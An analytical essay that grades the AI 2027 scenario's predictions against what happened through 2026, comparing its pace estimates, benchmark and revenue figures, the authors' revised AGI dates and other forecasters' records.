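*AI 2027* contains more numbers, so it is easier to grade. An early attempt, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), concluded that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and that reality was only about a month behind. That delay matters because the scenario was less than half a year old. Covering four months of the scenario in five is 80% of the predicted pace, and at that pace something due after two years takes two and a half.

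The check was also too lenient. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), and AI still hadn't reached 85% by the end of the year. The best score at the time of the prediction was about 72%, so a forecast of no change would have missed by about 2.5 points instead of 10.5.

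Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated a pace for each of their quantitative predictions, where 100% means that reality is keeping up with the scenario. In February 2026, they put the overall pace at roughly 65%.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
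| Leading company's head start over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The measured pace depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gives a less flattering 58–66%. They argue, reasonably, that computing power shouldn't make up nearly half the score, since most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with it.

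The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast they count. Time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their 2025 model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, but at 66% of the pace in the mistaken graph they had posted on social media.

Their grade for how much AI speeds up AI research was especially low, partly because they had changed their minds about the starting point. Suppose they had thought that AI was already making research 1.3 times as fast in April 2025, and would make it 1.5 times as fast a year later. If they now think the true figures were 1.1 and 1.3, AI's help grew by as much as they expected. But measured from the original starting point of 1.3, it made no progress at all. (These figures are invented.)

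Dividing the scenario's timings by the pace of real events gives adjusted dates. If reality moves at 65% of the scenario's speed, an event due after 24 months takes 24/0.65, or about 37 months. The table counts from April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out. Its scenario dates, following Lifland and Kokotajlo, are the start of 2027 for the full automation of coding and the end of that year for superintelligence.

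| Pace | Event due after 24 months | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 37 months | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | 32 months | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | 27 months | March 2027 | April 2028 |

A preliminary analysis in July raised the estimated pace to about 75%. In August, the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%, depending on which metrics it included and how it combined them. Actual progress may not have sped up that much, though, because the group had stopped counting some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The SWE-bench Verified prediction was one of the furthest off, so dropping it probably raised the estimate.

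The group also acknowledged errors in the story itself. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and makes acquiring chips a priority, which doesn't seem to have happened. American companies' security was worse than in the story. The largest numerical error was in how much the public would care about AI. But the scenario was close on China's lag. It put China's best models about six months behind America's, and in August the group estimated about seven.

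### Five months ahead

In August, reality still seemed to be moving more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario. But in November, the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

The two grades can't both measure the same progress through the scenario. At a pace of 75%, the period from April 2025 to mid-August 2026 covers about 12 months of the scenario and reaches its April 2026. Being five months ahead in November 2026 means having reached its April 2027. For both to be right, events would have had to cover a year of the scenario in under three months.

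The August grade combined revenue, computing power, public opinion and several other measures, whereas the November grade covered only how much AI accelerates AI progress, one of the measures on which reality had seemed furthest behind the scenario. Either AI's help with research had jumped since the summer, or the team had been underestimating it.

The 1.7 figure is ahead of schedule even though *AI 2027* has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, because the 1.7 applies to all AI progress, including the part that comes from more chips. The team's 2025 model uses a rough rule that half of progress comes from algorithms. On that rule, software research would have to go 2.4 times as fast to give 1.7 overall, since 1.7 is the average of 2.4 and 1. METR's low figure of 1.3 would give only about 1.5 for software, which is behind the scenario.

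The five-month lead therefore depends on one uncertain estimate, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for it. Mother Jones reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Naam would grade the same autumn very differently, using OpenAI's data on real work. A grader can find that real progress is ahead of *AI 2027* or well behind it, depending on which of these measures they choose.

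A constant pace was a poor guide because it assumes that reality will stay slower than the scenario by the same proportion. In *AI 2027*, progress accelerates once AI does much of the research, and the date when this begins matters more than how fast revenue grew in 2025. Suppose reality runs at 75% of the scenario's pace for 16 months. In that time, it covers 12 months of the story, and the scenario looks a third too fast. If reality then runs at 150%, the next 12 months of the story take only eight, and an event due after 24 months happens on time.

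### Later, then earlier

The team's forecasts moved later for most of 2025, then earlier in 2026. The AI Futures Project has published a history of the authors' median dates for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 dates are based on the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported in its first-quarter update.

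| When they forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In November 2026 the group gave a 35–65% chance that such AI would arrive before 2028. Some of the wording had changed by then. Until August, the authors hadn't agreed on whether their forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Since then, all their forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That change alone makes the dates earlier for anyone who had been allowing for a slowdown.

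A median should move later as time passes without transformative AI, but by less than Kokotajlo's did. In the invented forecast from the first section, a year without transformative AI moves the median by only about three months. Kokotajlo's moved by more than two years between April 2025 and January 2026.

Many of the changes had sensible reasons. Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 after correcting the team's model and learning of a METR trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. In April 2026, both men moved their forecasts earlier because new models could complete much longer tasks. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That change reflected his opinion of what the evidence means, and a less impressed forecaster could have kept the estimate at three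 years.

If forecasters can guess which way their next revision will go, they should make it now. Kokotajlo's median moved later four times in a row, then moved earlier three times, in April, August and November. These runs suggest he may have adjusted too little each time, but runs this short also happen by chance.

The August forecast is stronger evidence of a weak model. The group had tried three ways of estimating when coding would be fully automated, based on time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The answers were surprisingly similar, and the group became somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR estimated an acceleration that was very unlikely under the model. All three methods used the same model and relied on the same people's guesses, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. The group had recognised part of this problem, admitting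 that it might have unconsciously picked numbers that fit its existing views.

The model's distribution for the present was too narrow, although the authors' forecasts covered wide ranges of dates. In the August update, the AI Futures Project gave Kokotajlo's 80% interval for full automation of coding as January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's as June 2027 to October 2070.

Correcting a model by instinct doesn't always work either. In April 2025 the team's model predicted superhuman coders in December 2028, and Lifland moved his median to 2030 in case the model left something out. In August 2026 he was glad he had, but by November he expected an even more capable AI, the superhuman researcher, in 2027, which makes the model's original date look better than his correction.

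Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people who made large revisions in November were making up for earlier failures to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying the same thing for months. In his thezvi post about METR's report, he writes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before the report came out. But METR's staff were also surprised, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, which suggests the problem wasn't limited to people who write scenarios.

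The revisions show that the authors respond to evidence and that their model's forecasts were overconfident. Forecasters could make the two easier to tell apart by writing down in advance how they would respond to particular results. In August, for example, Kokotajlo could have published the median he would move to if METR found a speed-up of 1.2, 1.5 or 1.7. Readers could then have seen how much of the November revision followed from the evidence and how much from a new way of interpreting it.

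### Forecasts made without a scenario

A fair test of *AI 2027* would compare it with forecasts from people who hadn't written a scenario. The closest available comparison is a survey that AI Digest ran for 2025, which Epoch AI analysed with the AI Futures Project. The survey's 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers and worried about AI. Half of them expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2030.

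| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
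| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents' forecasts were more accurate than a forecast of no change on every benchmark, though only slightly on SWE-bench Verified. On public concern, a forecast of no change would have been much more accurate than theirs. They underestimated revenue by almost half. The $4.7 billion figure was already out of date, but even tripling the true figure of about $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of $19 billion, which was still too low.

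They were worse at forecasting risk. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. Many correctly doubted that AI would invent new kinds of threat, but they didn't expect it to give useful help to people with only basic training.

The survey and the scenario both overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern. *AI 2027* did better on revenue, but it was written later, with newer figures. Lifland also helped with both projects, so the comparison can't show that writing a story made anyone's forecasts better or worse. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the questions as those who expected it later, so a good score for 2025 is little evidence of who is right about the 2030s.

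In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, and the superforecasters were further off, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months. Most forecasters on the panel he had joined expected AI to reach a time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, but they had $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* projected that its leading company would be earning only $38 billion a year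 in September, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd had made the same mistake. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% in September. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small, when on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

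Some things moved no faster than people expected. Like most forecasters, Todd correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Anyone who expected AI to improve quickly and daily life to change slowly would have been mostly right over these 18 months, but that pattern could end if AI starts to automate research or whole jobs.

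### The scenarios people remember

Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed, and Astral Codex Ten introduced it in 2025 by praising how much an earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, had got right, with a few exceptions. The praise for the earlier scenario is subject to a selection effect. If 100 people each write a five-year scenario, and each has a 5% chance of doing very well by luck, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. Readers will hear about that one, and its writer will seem to be very good at forecasting.

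Kokotajlo's record probably isn't just luck, since his scenario contained dozens of checkable claims, many of them hard to get right. *AI 2027* is a cleaner test because it was famous before anyone knew how it would turn out. But its authors did most of the grading themselves, and so far they have graded only the part before AI takes over AI research, which is easier to predict.

Other people wrote vignettes at the 2021 AI Impacts workshop where Kokotajlo began his, but theirs are much less well known. Grading all the vignettes by the same rules, with the names removed, would show how unusual the accuracy of his was.
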